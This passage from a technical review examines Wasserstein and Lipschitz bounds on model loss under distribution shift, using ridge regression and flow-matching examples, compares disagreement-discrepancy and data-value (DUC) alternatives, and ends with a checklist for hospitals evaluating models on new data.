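Anjidani and colleagues use an example to defend the bound's structure, which they call "asymptotically sharp in its scaling". They argue that for small shifts, the bound and the true change in loss both grow in proportion to the shift. The example uses ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error plus a penalty λ times the squared weights. Inputs have mean 0 under P and mean μ under Q, and their spread is the same under both.

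With one input, the weights that ridge regression finds on P and Q are

w_P = w\*/(1 + λ) and w_Q = w\*(1 + μ²)/(1 + μ² + λ),

where w\* is the true weight. If w\* and λ are both 1 and μ is 0.1, the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.5025. Apart from noise, which is the same for both models, the expected squared error on P is (w − 1)². It falls from 0.25 to 0.2475, an improvement of about 0.0025.

Halving the shift to 0.05 cuts the improvement to a quarter, about 0.0006. The true change is therefore proportional to μ². The paper's appendix first derives a weight change proportional to μ², but a few lines later treats the change as proportional to μ.

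The bound, by contrast, is proportional to μ, because W1 equals μ. Strictly, it is infinite, because squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs are unbounded. If errors never exceeded 3, L would be about 3 and the shift term would be 0.3, about 120 times the true change. At a shift of 0.05, the ratio would be about 240, so the bound gets looser relative to the true change as the two datasets get closer.

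The model also improves in this example. The shifted inputs are larger on average, so the penalty pulls the weight down less, and the learned weight is closer to the true weight. TRACE bounds the absolute change, so a rule that rejects updates with large bounds could reject improvements.

### Evidence from other bounds

The same problems arise with image generators. Flow matching is a way to generate images by moving random noise gradually towards realistic images, with a neural network supplying the velocity at each step. Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, trained such generators on all or part of a collection of celebrity portraits. They then calculated a published bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance between generated and real data:

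W2 ≤ exp(∫L_t dt) · ε.

L_t is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity at time t, and ε is the root-mean-square error in the velocity. The exponential appears because an early error can grow at every later step. Here the exponential multiplied ε by about 24.

| Training data | Bound on W2 |
|---|---|
| All portraits | 1,470 |
| Six reduced sets chosen by loss, gradient or cluster | 1,500–1,520 |
| Half the clusters removed | 1,700 |

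For comparison, the paths of images that started from unrelated noise were on average only about 80 apart. Briq and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are often too large to be practical. The bounds also ranked the generators differently from FID. The generator trained on balanced clusters had a higher bound than the one trained on all portraits (1,510 against 1,470) but a better FID (22.8 against 24.2).

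The bounds that Briq and colleagues computed were not guaranteed to hold, because they used the median Lipschitz constant over sampled points instead of the maximum and applied one model's constant to all the others. They also measured velocity errors against a formula that would reproduce the training images exactly, so even a good generator has an error by this measure if it makes new images.

The bound worked better as an alarm. Removing half the clusters raised it by about 16%, while the other reductions raised it by 2–3%. Removing whole groups of images also changed the generators' output most clearly. This is one observation on one dataset, so a hospital would need to observe more failures, and repeated runs without failures, before choosing an alarm threshold.

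*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a bound on how much data shifts affect recurrent neural networks used in energy forecasting. The bound held for every shift tested but was looser for two of the three kinds of shift. Any sufficiently loose bound would also have held, so a lack of violations doesn't show that a bound is informative.

### Alternatives when target labels are missing

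Without target labels, a hospital can also look for the worst plausible labelling. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do this by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on substitute data and disagree with it on target data. Suppose the model's error rate on the substitute data is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of the substitute scans and 20% of the target scans. If the critic were always right, the model's error rate would be 15 percentage points higher on the target data than on the substitute data, so the estimated limit on its target error rate is 25%. With 1,000 scans from each hospital, allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence adds 8.7 points to that limit.

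This method applies directly to error rates and needs no Lipschitz constant. It assumes that the true labels increase the error by no more than the critic's labels would. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on image datasets, the bound held almost every time and remained informative when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. However, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that the assumption can fail in practice, partly because training with the usual objectives may not produce the critic that disagrees most.

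*Entropic Projection Alignment* estimates target performance instead of bounding it. It reweights the substitute examples so that selected averages match those of the target data, while changing the distribution as little as possible in KL divergence. The estimate is the weighted average loss. Because it uses only existing examples, it contains no direct information about target scans unlike any in the substitute data.

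### Predicting the gain from more data

For deciding which dataset to collect next, predicting the improvement may be better than bounding the loss. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Predicting data value before collection*, predict the improvement with a coefficient called DUC, the predicted fraction by which a new dataset would reduce excess risk. Excess risk is the difference between the model's expected loss on the target and the lowest possible expected loss on the target.

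The method assumes that datasets differ in many small, random ways. It divides a common population into groups by both inputs and outcomes. In each dataset, every group's share is multiplied by its own random weight. The same weights change the inputs and the outcomes, so differences in inputs indicate how large the unseen differences in outcomes are likely to be.

In the simplest case, where the target is fixed and the other datasets vary independently, n examples from a dataset are worth

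1/(1/n + v)

target examples, where v measures how far the dataset tends to differ from the target. The DUC is the new dataset's worth divided by the total worth of all the data. In an example from the paper, a developer has 50 target examples and 1,000 substitute examples with v = 0.1. The substitutes are worth only 9.9 target examples. Adding 100 target examples would reduce excess risk by 62.5%, while adding 200 more substitutes would reduce it by about 0.03%. However many substitutes the developer collects, they are never worth more than ten target examples.

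The general formula also allows for datasets that differ from the target in similar ways. Zhang and Rothenhäusler estimate it as a squared partial correlation, ρ², computed from the averages of input features. This requires the target population's averages but no outcomes from the new dataset. The estimate becomes more precise as the number of features, k, grows. The paper gives its standard error as (1 − ρ²)²/√k, but the usual approximation for a squared correlation is 2ρ(1 − ρ²)/√k. With 100 features and ρ² = 0.5, the usual approximation gives 0.071 and the paper's formula gives 0.025, so the estimates are less certain than the paper's formula implies.

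One test was to predict incomes in California from 30 local survey responses and 1,000 from one of ten other states. The DUC was highest for New York and New Jersey, which gave better predictions than most other states. KL divergence and a classifier trained to tell the states apart also rated these two highly but overrated Texas. In a test on cholesterol levels in 2017, the dataset with the highest DUC was the second best, while the two competing methods picked a worse one. Neither test included the Wasserstein distance.

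Unlike a Wasserstein bound, the method predicts only an average improvement and does not limit the loss for any particular dataset. It also assumes that shifts are random, which excludes systematic changes such as a new scanner that brightens every image. A dataset with the right inputs but switched labels would look excellent despite violating this assumption. The theorem requires a smooth, strictly convex loss, although the rankings were still reasonably accurate for random forests, which do not meet this condition.

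### A checklist

1. Decide on the highest acceptable loss, and calculate the largest L · W1 that would still allow approval.
2. Find out how many target examples can be labelled. If √(log(40)/(2n)) is smaller than L · W1, a direct test will usually be more informative.
3. If both an old and a new model exist, run them on the same target inputs before measuring any distance between datasets.
4. For a guarantee, confirm that L is proven for all the data involved, that the estimate of W1 is not too low, and that both use the same distance. Include labels in that distance, or justify leaving them out.
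5. Compare the resulting limit with the largest possible loss and with the loss of a model that gives every class equal probability.
6. For a ranking, train models on a few of the candidate datasets and check whether the score orders them correctly. Compare it with a simpler score.
7. For an alarm, record the score while nothing is changing, and test it on known failures.
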